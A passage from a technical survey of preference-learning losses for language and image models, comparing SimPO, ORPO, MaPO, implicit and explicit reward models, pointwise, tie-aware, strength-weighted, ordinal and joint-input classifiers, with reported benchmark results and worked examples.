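The scores $r_w$ and $r_l$ are either log odds, as in ORPO, or averaged log-likelihoods, as in SimPO. Here $\gamma$ is a weight, not a target margin. The last term lowers the probability of the rejected answer whatever happens to the chosen one. It can only have an effect if the program averages the probability over tokens, because the raw probability of a long answer is so close to zero that $\log(1-\pi)$ hardly changes.

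UltraFeedback includes GPT-4 ratings on a ten-point scale, which set the weights. If one answer scores at least 7 and the other below 4, all three weights are 1. If both score at least 7, the method only imitates the chosen answer. If both score below 4, it only suppresses the rejected answer and doesn't teach the model to write the slightly better one. The ratings matter for many pairs, since GPT-4 rated both answers about the same in roughly 17% of them.

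The odds version won most comparisons. A separate preference classifier favoured its answers over SimPO's 65.7% of the time and over KTO's 60.5%. On news summaries, its share of wins was 22.9%, against 15.2% for KTO and 13.7% for the averaged-likelihood version. Diverse Preference Learning uses ratings that SimPO and ORPO do not receive, so its lead is better evidence for the value of that information than for the form of the loss. Nath and colleagues also chose its weights using validation data, an advantage the other methods did not get.

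### Image generators without a reference

For images, *Margin-aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (2024) introduces MaPO, whose loss has the same two-part structure as CPO and ORPO:

$$L_{\mathrm{MaPO}} = L_{\mathrm{simple}}(x^w) + \beta\, L_{\mathrm{margin}}(x^w, x^l)$$

The first part is the ordinary denoising loss on the preferred image, which replaces the next-token loss. The second part trains the generator to separate the preferred image from the rejected one. The margin is deliberately small, because a generator that pushes rejected images away without limit can get worse overall even while it learns the preference.

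MaPO removes the reference model because of what the paper calls *reference mismatch*. A loss tied to a frozen copy of the generator makes it harder to train the model towards a style that people prefer but the generator rarely produces, or away from one that it favours but people reject. The paper reports that MaPO overcame both kinds of mismatch. In both, a pull towards the base model is plainly unwanted, so the results don't show that removing the reference helps when the base model is already close to what people like.

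### Falling probabilities and drift

The loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so training can lower both. This is harmless for a classifier, but if a generator's log-likelihoods for both answers fall by 3, it becomes about 20 times less likely to write either one.

Suppose SimPO training changes the typical token probability of a chosen answer from 0.60 to 0.45, and that of the rejected answer from 0.55 to 0.20. With $\beta = 2$, the score difference grows from 0.17 to 1.62, which is clear progress under the SimPO objective. But if the chosen answer has 100 tokens, the model is now about three trillion times less likely to write it. That probability has gone to texts nobody has judged, which may be better paraphrases or nonsense.

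When Meng and colleagues raised SimPO's target margin, the model ranked held-out pairs more accurately, but the average log-likelihood of chosen answers fell. The win rate rose at first, then dropped even as ranking accuracy kept improving. They warn that a large margin can eventually make the model degenerate.

Earlier methods had the same problem. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated robots using the generator's own log-probabilities as scores, also without a reference. The paper points out that a generator's probabilities must add up to 1, so it can't add a constant to all its scores. With unlimited preference data, this fixes the zero point that a classifier leaves open. With a limited dataset, however, many solutions reach the same loss, and some put high probability on actions that never appear in the data.

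Their remedy is to weight the rejected side by less than 1. If the score difference is $\log \pi(y_w) - 0.5 \log \pi(y_l)$, raising both log-probabilities by 1 increases the difference by 0.5. Among solutions that would otherwise tie, the one that keeps more probability on behaviour in the dataset then has the lowest loss. The next-token terms in CPO, ORPO and Diverse Preference Learning serve the same purpose more directly.

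DPO's reference ties the generator to its base model, but none of these additions does. CPO and ORPO hold the generator near the chosen outputs instead, which is a good substitute if those outputs are good and varied. SimPO's loss has no such term. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a low learning rate, training data that cover many subjects, and the tendency of large models to retain existing knowledge. They found that the KL divergence from the starting model on chosen answers was reasonably small. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but acknowledge that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while the generator's output deteriorates.

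*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) raises a further concern about factual errors. It derives SimPO's gradient and shows that the target margin keeps pushing after the chosen answer is already the more likely one, which raises the model's confidence in the chosen wording whether or not it is true. According to the paper, this strong push ends when the chosen answer leads by $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-likelihood, but the gradient factor is still 0.5 there and fades only gradually beyond it. A plain Bradley-Terry loss never stops pushing either, so the margin strengthens an existing pressure. Experiments are needed to measure how often this leads to confident false statements.

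### How well likelihoods rank

Training on likelihoods would be less worrying if they ranked answers as well as an explicit scorer does, but early evidence was discouraging. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often preference-trained models gave the preferred answer the higher probability. For most models, the rate was below 60% on common datasets. On one dataset, four well-known models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by raw likelihood and 53% to 54% by average likelihood. Some of the difference between the two measures comes from the length effect, since preferred answers tend to be longer.

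Chen and colleagues also worked out how well a perfectly trained model would do. If a share $\alpha$ of people prefer the chosen answer, the ideal DPO model satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 58, so even a mild majority would outweigh a reference model that gave the rejected answer 50 times the likelihood of the preferred one. For the four models, the ideal raw-likelihood accuracy was between 93% and 99% at typical values of $\beta$. In practice, DPO rarely reversed the reference model's ranking, so the trained models kept most of its ranking errors.

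Scoring by likelihood alone is a harsh test of DPO, which trains the change in likelihood from the reference model rather than the likelihood itself. Meng and colleagues found that average likelihood misranked about half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly. Scoring with the implicit reward is a fairer test.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran that test with three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Explicit scorers and implicit rewards were about equally accurate on new pairs from the training source, with the explicit scorer ahead in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other sources, the explicit scorer was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy fell by 3% on average and 7% at most.

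Labels from the explicit scorer also improved the generator more. Lin and colleagues used each kind of scorer to label new answers for two more rounds of DPO. The generator's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with labels from the explicit scorer, and to 11.1% with labels from the implicit reward.

### The same model with a different score

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the gap. They trained both kinds of scorer from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same Bradley-Terry loss. The explicit scorer added the usual scoring layer, and the implicit one used DPO's implicit reward.

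Their simplest experiment used prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen answers that agree, ending in "yes" or "sure", and four rejected ones that disagree, ending in "no" or "never". They trained on 80 prompts and tested the scorers on reworded answers ending in words such as "absolutely" and "nope". The figures are averages over four small language models.

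| Answers | Prompts | Explicit scorer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | training and new | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | training | 1 | 0.022 |
| Reworded | new | 1 | 0.019 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the implicit reward ranked the reworded answers in almost exactly the wrong order. It scored "nope" above "absolutely", even though it had learned the training pairs perfectly.

The mechanism is easiest to see with answers of one token. Suppose that training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the model's internal representations, written $h$, fixed. For an explicit scorer, one training step on a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ changes the score of any other answer $\bar y$ by

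$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is the gradient factor. The inner product in angle brackets measures how closely the new answer's representation lines up with the difference between the other two. Language models represent "absolutely" and "yes" in similar ways, so raising the score of "yes" also raises the score of "absolutely".

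A likelihood uses separate weights for each token in the vocabulary. Training on "yes" over "no" in the same setting changes only the weights for those two tokens, so the gap between "absolutely" and "nope" stays the same however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward's accuracy on such unseen tokens remains exactly 0.5, while an explicit scorer can rank them correctly if the representations are well organised.

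Longer answers make the problem worse. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely takes probability from other words that would fit there. The formula for longer answers multiplies each similarity between representations by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "absolutely" 0.3 and a third word 0.3 in both contexts. The coefficient linking a chosen "yes" to another "yes" is then 0.54, but the one linking it to "absolutely" is −0.36. The more similar the two contexts are, the more training on "yes" lowers the probability of "absolutely". The rejected answer has an opposite effect. With one-token answers, the two effects together leave the ranking of unseen words unchanged, but with longer answers they may not balance, and in this experiment the resulting order was nearly always wrong.

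The derivation assumes fixed representations, but the predicted failure also occurred in experiments that trained every weight. These experiments are an extreme case, however, because they used only four wordings on each side, whereas larger datasets contain many ways to say the same thing.

### Chat, maths and code

Razin and colleagues next trained scorers on two ordinary datasets, 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions from RewardMATH. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the scorers trained on UltraFeedback, they also had GPT-4.1 reword the test answers or translate them into French and Spanish.

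| Training data | Test data | Explicit scorer | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | new pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | new pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

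Explicit scorers did better whenever the test kept the subject and changed the wording. The most striking result is in the fifth row, where the implicit reward's accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance when the maths came from a different source. The explicit scorer also did better on new UltraFeedback pairs. Razin and colleagues attribute this to wording too, because new chat answers express familiar ideas in new words. Lin and colleagues instead found a tie on familiar data, possibly because they trained on much larger datasets.

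In the third row, the implicit reward does better instead. After training on chat, it scored 73.7% against the explicit scorer's 51.3% on maths from RewardBench and 83.0% against 75.4% on code, though the two tied at about 59% on RewardMATH. Training on maths gave a similar result for code, 74.0% against 60.4%. This lead doesn't show in the last row's average because both scorers were slightly worse than guessing on chat. Razin and colleagues leave open the reason for the implicit reward's lead. They used so few training pairs that the result may not carry over to explicit scorers trained on millions, but it rules out a blanket claim that explicit scorers generalise better.

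Explicit scorers also separated the two answers in a pair more widely than implicit rewards did. The average gap on new UltraFeedback pairs, divided by the spread of each scorer's values, was 1.01 for explicit scorers and 0.81 for implicit rewards. Wider gaps give reinforcement learning a clearer signal.

A third kind of scorer prompts the language model to judge whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "Yes" as the score. It reached 71.4% on new UltraFeedback pairs and 66.6% on reworded ones, much like the explicit scorer. This score is also a probability from the language model, so the problem comes specifically from using the probabilities of the answer's own words.

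### Whether the reference model is to blame

The reference model does not seem to have caused the gap between the implicit reward, which includes it, and the explicit scorer, which does not. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities don't change during training and drop out of the formula for how a training step changes a score.

An experiment in the paper's appendix confirms this for one model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Razin and colleagues trained it on UltraFeedback with the plain log-likelihood as the score and no reference model. As before, it was less accurate than explicit scorers on reworded answers and equally or more accurate on maths and code. They also gave the explicit scorer the average representation of all the answer's tokens instead of only the last token's, and the gap remained.

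This test used the summed log-likelihood, so it covers the bare loss at the start of this section but not SimPO. SimPO averages over tokens, which changes how much each token counts, but words still compete for probability. Its score should therefore have the same weakness, though I infer this from how the score works and not from a test.

Another proposed explanation for the gap is that a model that scores answers by their likelihood must learn to write correct answers in order to score them highly, and writing them is often harder than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is, in general, very hard. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the chosen answer and an invalid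 one as the rejected answer.

On new networks, the explicit scorer ranked 98.0% of pairs correctly and the implicit reward 99.3%. But when the researchers sampled one route per network from the implicit model, none was valid, even for the networks it had trained on. A model can thus rank answers almost perfectly without being able to write them, so having to both score and generate can't be the general reason implicit rewards rank badly.

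A theorem in the paper explains how this is possible. Suppose the base model answers correctly once in a billion attempts. Training that doubles the probability of every correct answer gives each one an implicit reward of $\beta \log 2$, while the rewards of incorrect answers stay near zero. The implicit reward then ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one, even though the model still succeeds only twice in a billion attempts.

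The argument depends on the reference model, which provides the starting probability against which each answer is measured. With likelihood alone, a scorer can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one only if its most probable output is correct. With SimPO's average likelihood, the answer with the highest average must be correct. Perfect ranking without a reference therefore requires much more of the generator, and the Hamiltonian test doesn't show that a model can achieve it, because that test used a reference.

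## Absolute labels, ties and classifiers that read both outputs

The standard loss reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser, and assumes each output has its own score. Other losses label each output separately, or keep details of the judgement such as ties and strength of preference. A single network can also read both outputs and predict the choice without giving each one a score.

### Winners as 1, losers as 0

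The simplest alternative ignores the pairing. Sun and colleagues split each pair into two examples, label the preferred output 1 and the rejected output 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one output at a time. The score $s$ is the classifier's *logit*, the number that goes into the sigmoid. For one pair, this pointwise loss is

$$L_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma(s_w) - \log\big(1 - \sigma(s_l)\big)$$

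For scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the pointwise loss is 1.176 and the Bradley-Terry loss is 0.371. The pointwise loss is always the larger of the two. It equals the logarithm of

$$(1 + e^{-s_w})(1 + e^{s_l}) = 1 + e^{s_l - s_w} + e^{-s_w} + e^{s_l}$$

and the Bradley-Terry loss is the logarithm of the first two terms alone. Training that lowers the pointwise loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the Bradley-Terry loss.

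Adding 5 to both scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss at 0.371 but raises the pointwise loss to 5.407, so pointwise scores have a fixed zero point. A score of 0 means that an output should win half of its comparisons. The output may still be unacceptable, because every pair has one winner and one loser, however bad both answers are.

Sun and colleagues justify the method with a condition they call *order consistency*. A learned score $\hat r$ meets it if the truly better output always gets the higher score:

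$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0$$

Any increasing function of the true utility $r$ passes this test and is sufficient for best-of-n selection. A classifier that agrees closely enough with noisy labels will also provably agree with most of the true order, but the guarantee is weak. If annotators are right at least 97% of the time on nearly every pair, and the classifier agrees with 99.5% of their labels, the theorem guarantees the correct order for only about 70% of pairs. Real labels are much less reliable than that, so the support for the method comes from experiments.

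### Winning on average and winning a given pair

A Bradley-Terry classifier estimates the chance that an output beats a particular opponent. A pointwise classifier estimates the chance that it beats a typical opponent from the dataset. Suppose half of the opponents have a utility of 0 and the other half have a utility of 4:

| True utility | Chance of beating an opponent at 0 | Chance of beating an opponent at 4 | Average chance | Pointwise score |
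|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 98% | 50% | 74% | 1.05 |

The order is right, but the two equal gaps in utility have shrunk to 0.45 and 0.60. This doesn't affect best-of-n, but it would change the signal for reinforcement learning, which uses the size of the score.

Pointwise scores can also put outputs in the wrong order if better outputs tend to be compared with stronger alternatives. An excellent answer that wins 40% of its comparisons with other excellent answers would get a lower pointwise score than a mediocre answer that wins 80% against poor ones. The Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the strength of the alternative. The problem is small when both answers in a pair are random samples from the same generator, as in the main experiments by Sun and colleagues, but many public datasets mix answers from weak and strong models.

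Those experiments included more than 12,000 training runs. Three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each used with and without fine-tuning, generated the answers. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, and the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from about 5% to 38%. They trained small classifiers on fixed embeddings, used each one to pick the best of 500 answers, and measured how much this selection improved the score given by the annotating reward model.

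The pointwise classifiers did better overall than the Bradley-Terry classifiers. With moderately noisy labels, they did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons, and their results worsened less as the noise increased. The Bradley-Terry classifiers did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The simulated annotators' error rates followed the same logistic curve that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a false assumption about annotators can't explain the model's weaker results overall.

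Human labels probably fall in the noisier range, judging by the disagreement on Anthropic-HH. But the experiments tested only small networks and decision trees, and a large language model may behave differently when all its weights are trained.

Pointwise training is also more convenient because it works with any off-the-shelf classifier. Sun and colleagues used neural networks and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Bradley-Terry training needs a model that can process both outputs with shared weights and learn from the difference.

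### Comparing answers to different prompts

Neither the pointwise loss nor the Bradley-Terry formula requires two outputs to share a prompt. Sun and colleagues therefore also asked their simulated annotators to compare answers to different prompts.

Two answers by one generator to the same prompt are often about equally good, so it is hard to tell which is better. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, so annotators should mislabel fewer of these pairs. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of quality distributions, comparing across prompts never lowers the expected share of correct labels.

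In the experiments, classifiers trained on cross-prompt comparisons did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. To find out why, the researchers had a reward model rank ten answers to each prompt. Comparing across prompts helped a lot when they paired the two middle-ranked answers, where same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful classifier, but it made little difference when they paired the best answer with the worst. The gaps between answers in randomly chosen same-prompt pairs were almost as small as those in the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets might benefit too.

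Comparisons across prompts would also reduce the problem of arbitrary zero points. If enough of them connect the prompts, the Bradley-Terry loss determines the scores up to one constant shared by all prompts, instead of a separate constant for each prompt.

It is unclear whether people could reliably compare responses to different prompts. They would have to decide, for example, whether polite advice about a late assignment is better than a correct answer to a maths question. The simulated annotators only had to subtract one score from another, and the researchers made them equally reliable for every kind of pair. The scores may also contain arbitrary offsets between prompts, in which case some cross-prompt labels reflected those offsets instead of quality.

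### Ratings and preferences from the same annotators

Labels of 1 and 0 still come from comparisons. A rating of a single output is a more fully absolute label, and the usual loss for it is the squared error, where $a$ is the annotator's rating:

$$L_{\text{rating}} = \big(r(x,y) - a\big)^2$$

Most datasets contain either ratings or direct comparisons, so a difference between two classifiers may come from the data instead of the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by collecting both kinds of label for the same answers. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Each annotator rated both answers on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better answer and recorded whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

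The two kinds of label mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases, so the comparisons captured differences that the five-point scale missed.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B in several ways and tested it on RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs.

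| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings for helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Ratings for all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Preferences, standard loss | 91.5 |
| Preferences, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences with the standard loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, then preferences weighted by strength | 93.7 |

With a test of this size, differences of about half a point could easily be chance, so ratings and strength-weighted preferences are tied. Preferences without their strength did somewhat worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that the label format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the label. Training on ratings first and preferences second gave the best result, which rose to 94.1 when they extrapolated the change in weights between the two stages.

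Ratings have a practical advantage that this accuracy test doesn't measure. The rating-trained classifier's scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful", so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The scores of the best preference-trained classifier ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on the same benchmark, and the training loss didn't tie any of them to a fixed meaning.

A 2025 method learns from both kinds of label at once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two final layers to one language model. If $f$ is the model's internal representation of an output, one layer, $\mathbf{w}_S$, returns a preference score and the other, $\mathbf{w}_M$, returns a rating for each of several qualities. The loss adds the two familiar terms:

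$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[-\log \sigma\big(\mathbf{w}_S^\top (f_w - f_l)\big)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\left[\big\|\mathbf{w}_M^\top f - \mathbf{a}\big\|^2\right]$$

The pairs and the ratings can come from different datasets. Both terms shape the shared representation, so each layer benefits from the other's data.

With Gemma 2B as the language model and 40,000 preference pairs, adding the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the preference layer's RewardBench average from 64.2 to 71.0. With 400,000 pairs, adding GPT-written ratings raised it from 68.2 to 72.8. The rating layer gained more in some runs. On Mistral 7B, for example, adding 40,000 preference pairs to the HelpSteer2 ratings raised the rating layer's average from 66.0 to 79.9.

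Joint training used more data than either method alone, so these gains don't prove that the combination itself helps. A separate experiment is more convincing because it added ratings only for examples already in the preference dataset. Zhang and colleagues found less reward hacking when they optimised a generator against the resulting classifier than against one from ordinary preference training. That test used another preference classifier, with 7 billion parameters, in place of human judgement.

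### Ties

Wang and colleagues did not let annotators rate two answers as equally good, but the annotators' average preference still rounded to zero for 22% of the pairs, which were left out of training. The standard loss can count such a pair as half a win for each answer, which pulls their scores together, but a model trained this way can't predict how often people will judge two answers equally good.

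A model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967 adds the tie as a third outcome. It assumes that people choose a winner only if the difference they perceive exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $m$ as the margin,

$$P(\text{1 wins}) = \sigma(m - \tau), \qquad P(\text{2 wins}) = \sigma(-m - \tau)$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(m - \tau) - \sigma(-m - \tau)$$

The Bradley-Terry-with-ties loss is the negative log probability of the outcome the annotator recorded. With $\tau = 0.693$, a win, a loss and a tie are equally likely when two outputs have equal scores. If one output scores 0.8 higher, it has a 53% chance of winning, an 18% chance of losing and a 29% chance of tying. Setting $\tau$ to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model.

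The threshold also affects training on pairs with a clear winner. Their loss is $-\log \sigma(m - \tau)$, which is the standard loss with a target margin of $\tau$. The network has to separate the two outputs further to reach the same confidence, while the loss on tied pairs favours a smaller separation. If a dataset contains no ties, a fixed threshold acts only as a target margin.

In *Reward Lightning* (2026), Cheng and colleagues name this as the objective for their video classifier, which caps the margins of easy pairs. On one benchmark of human choices between videos, the classifier was right on 86.6% of pairs with ties excluded and 72.2% with ties included. On a second benchmark, GenAI-Bench, the figures were 78.4% and 59.9%. It beat every other classifier in the comparison on all four measures.

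Removing the margin cap lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 62.2%, but the researchers didn't test the effect of the tie outcome, so these results don't show that modelling ties helped. Including tied pairs hurt the trained classifier almost as much as it hurt a random baseline built on the same video model. The relative drop was about 17% for both on the first benchmark, and on GenAI-Bench it was 24% for the classifier and 26% for the baseline. Nearly all of the classifier's advantage therefore seems to come from pairs with a clear winner.

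### Strength of preference

Many annotators record how much better the winner is, and there are two common ways to use this. Let $k$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a target margin that depends on the strength:

$$L_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l - k)$$

Wang and colleagues instead multiply the whole loss by the strength, which has the same effect as repeating a strong preference two or three times in the dataset:

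$$L_{\text{scaled}} = -k \log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

The two losses differ most on pairs that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin. The table compares the gradient factors.

| Recorded strength | Current margin | Standard loss | Target margin | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.550 | 0.310 |
| Much better | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.900 | 0.930 |
| Much better | 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.054 |

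A target margin keeps pushing these pairs apart, while the scaled loss mostly leaves them alone.

Scaling also changes what the classifier predicts when annotators disagree. Suppose 60% of people find output A slightly better and 40% find output B much better. With the standard loss, the classifier learns to predict a 60% chance that A is preferred. The scaled loss gives A a weight of 0.6 and B a weight of 1.2, so the classifier predicts 33% for A and ranks B higher. A developer may want this, but the prediction no longer estimates the share of people who prefer A.

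The measured benefits are uneven, and small compared with the effect of better labels. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a target margin and the standard loss both scored 91.5 on RewardBench, while scaling scored 92.7. Zhang and colleagues found that a target margin raised the average by about two points with either 40,000 or 400,000 pairs, but accuracy on safety questions fell from 66.2 to 56.8 with the smaller dataset. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tested a target margin on role-playing conversations, where pairwise accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0% with role-play data alone and from 73.8% to 75.3% with general data added.

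Developers can also use preference strength to decide what to do with close pairs. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked at two popular datasets in which language models had rated the answers. In about half of the pairs, the ratings differed by less than one point. They divided one dataset, UltraFeedback, into three groups by the size of the gap and trained a generator with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The generator performed worse the closer the ratings were.

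Earlier work often discarded close pairs for this reason. Pang and colleagues instead use DPO for the clear pairs and, for the close ones, train the generator only to imitate the preferred answer. In their main experiment, the close pairs were the 7,387 whose ratings differed by less than half a point. This worked better than discarding them, presumably because both answers in a close pair are often good enough to learn from. A separate classifier doesn't write answers, so it can't be trained this way. The nearest equivalent would be to train it on the individual ratings of the close pairs.

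### Ordinal quality levels

A classifier can also return a probability for each of several ratings. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, a language model reads one answer and assigns probabilities to the digits 1 to 9, and the training program rescales them to add up to 1. The chance that the chosen answer wins is the chance that its rating is higher than the rejected answer's, if the two ratings are independent:

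$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} p(s \mid x, y_w) \sum_{t=1}^{s-1} p(t \mid x, y_l)$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6, and gives the rejected answer equal chances of a 6 and a 5. The chosen answer then wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the ratings are equal with probability 0.2. For ranking, each answer's score is its average rating, here 6.6 and 5.5.

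Preference pairs alone don't determine what a rating of 7 means, so the method also labels some answers good, normal or bad. It trains the model to rate good answers 7 to 9, normal answers 4 to 6 and bad answers 1 to 3. If the loss counted only combinations of ratings within these ranges, it would not favor a 9 over a 7 for a good answer paired with a bad one. The method therefore widens the set of combinations that count, so that a higher rating for the chosen answer still lowers the loss.

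Replacing the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered accuracy by 1.1% to 2.1%, depending on the benchmark. On role-playing conversations, the paper also measured how often the highest-scoring answer was good and the lowest-scoring one was bad. The overall figure averages these results with pairwise accuracy and a looser version of the first test.

| Loss, with role-play and general data | Pairwise accuracy | Overall |
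|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 73.8 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a target margin | 75.3 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 74.4 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality levels | 75.8 | 70.2 |

Adding a target margin to the standard loss removes most of the ordinal loss's advantage, so the quality levels seem to matter more than the form of the loss.

The levels also made the scores more meaningful. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 10.6% to 5.2%. The model gave scores of 7 to 9 to most answers that experts had picked as good, and scores of 1 to 3 to most that they had picked as bad. However, levels did not always improve ranking. On RewardBench, the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 88.9%. The paper attributes this drop to the levels for the general data, which an AI system assigned with only simple manual correction.

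### Reading both outputs at once

All the classifiers so far read one output at a time. A *joint-input classifier* reads the prompt and both outputs together and returns a single number $g$:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(g(x, y_1, y_2)\big)$$

A classifier that reads both outputs can compare their details directly, for instance detecting that two otherwise identical summaries give different dates. It can also represent preference cycles, such as the one in the earlier 70% example.

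When a classifier reads both outputs together, their order matters, so training has to randomise it. If the winner always came first, the network could learn to choose the first output. Even with random order, a network may favour one position, and people may too. In the data from Wang and colleagues, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, though this could be because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

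One remedy is to train on every pair in both orders. When Wang and colleagues left this out for a classifier that explains its choice before making it, the score on RewardBench fell from 88.1 to 86.8. Training in both orders reduces position bias but doesn't guarantee consistent answers. Suppose the network returns 1.0 when A comes first and 0.4 when B comes first. It then predicts that the first output will win either way, with probabilities of 73% and 60%. Developers can enforce consistency by running the network in both orders and taking half the difference:

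$$\tilde g(x, y_1, y_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[g(x, y_1, y_2) - g(x, y_2, y_1)\big]$$

In the example, this gives 0.3, or a 57% chance that A is preferred. Swapping the outputs now changes only the sign, a property called *antisymmetry*. Bradley-Terry classifiers have it automatically.

Reading both outputs together has not clearly improved accuracy. The best classifier of this kind that Wang and colleagues trained scored 90.0 on RewardBench, against 92.7 for a model trained with the strength-weighted preference loss. They suspect that the task is harder because the network has to judge both answers and then compare them. Their joint-input classifiers also generated text instead of returning a score, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading both outputs.

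*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* includes a more closely matched comparison among its baselines. Over four benchmarks, a joint-input classifier with 27 billion parameters averaged 69.0 and a Bradley-Terry classifier of the same size averaged 68.6. The paper also reports an average that excludes RewardBench because of known data contamination, and on that average the joint-input classifier was behind, 62.9 to 64.3. It also did worse on the benchmark of human preferences, 65.8 to 68.3. If cycles were common in those preferences, the joint-input classifier should have had an advantage there.

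Finding the best of 16 answers takes 16 runs of a Bradley-Terry classifier, but comparing every pair with a joint-input classifier takes 120 runs, or 240 in both orders. With 500 candidates, there are 124,750 pairs. A knockout tournament among n candidates needs only n − 1 comparisons, but if preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on how the candidates are paired. A joint-input classifier also can't score a single output, so reinforcement learning needs something to compare each output with, such as a fixed set of other answers.

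### Representing cycles with one reading per output

The General Preference Model, which Yifan Zhang and co-authors introduced in 2024, avoids most of this cost. Its network reads each output once, but returns several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, an output gets two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the log odds that output 1 beats output 2 are

$$g(y_1, y_2) = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2$$

Swapping the outputs reverses the sign, so the model is antisymmetric by construction. If $b$ is 1 for every output, the formula reduces to $a_1 - a_2$, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Larger versions sum several such terms.

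If each output's two numbers are plotted as a point on a plane, three outputs spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of about 0.99 give log odds of 0.85 for A over B, B over C and C over A, which reproduces the 70% cycle. For 16 candidates, the network runs 16 times, and the 120 pairwise comparisons are simple arithmetic. The developer still needs a rule for choosing among outputs that beat one another in a cycle, such as taking the one with the highest average win rate.

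Ordinal ratings can also represent weak cycles. Suppose the model predicts that output A is equally likely to be rated 2, 4 or 9, output B 1, 6 or 8, and output C 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. All three have an average rating of 5, and the cycle disappears when the classifier reduces each distribution to a single score. Independent ratings can't produce a cycle of three outputs in which each beats the next with 70% probability, because the limit is about 62%.

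### Language models as ready-made classifiers

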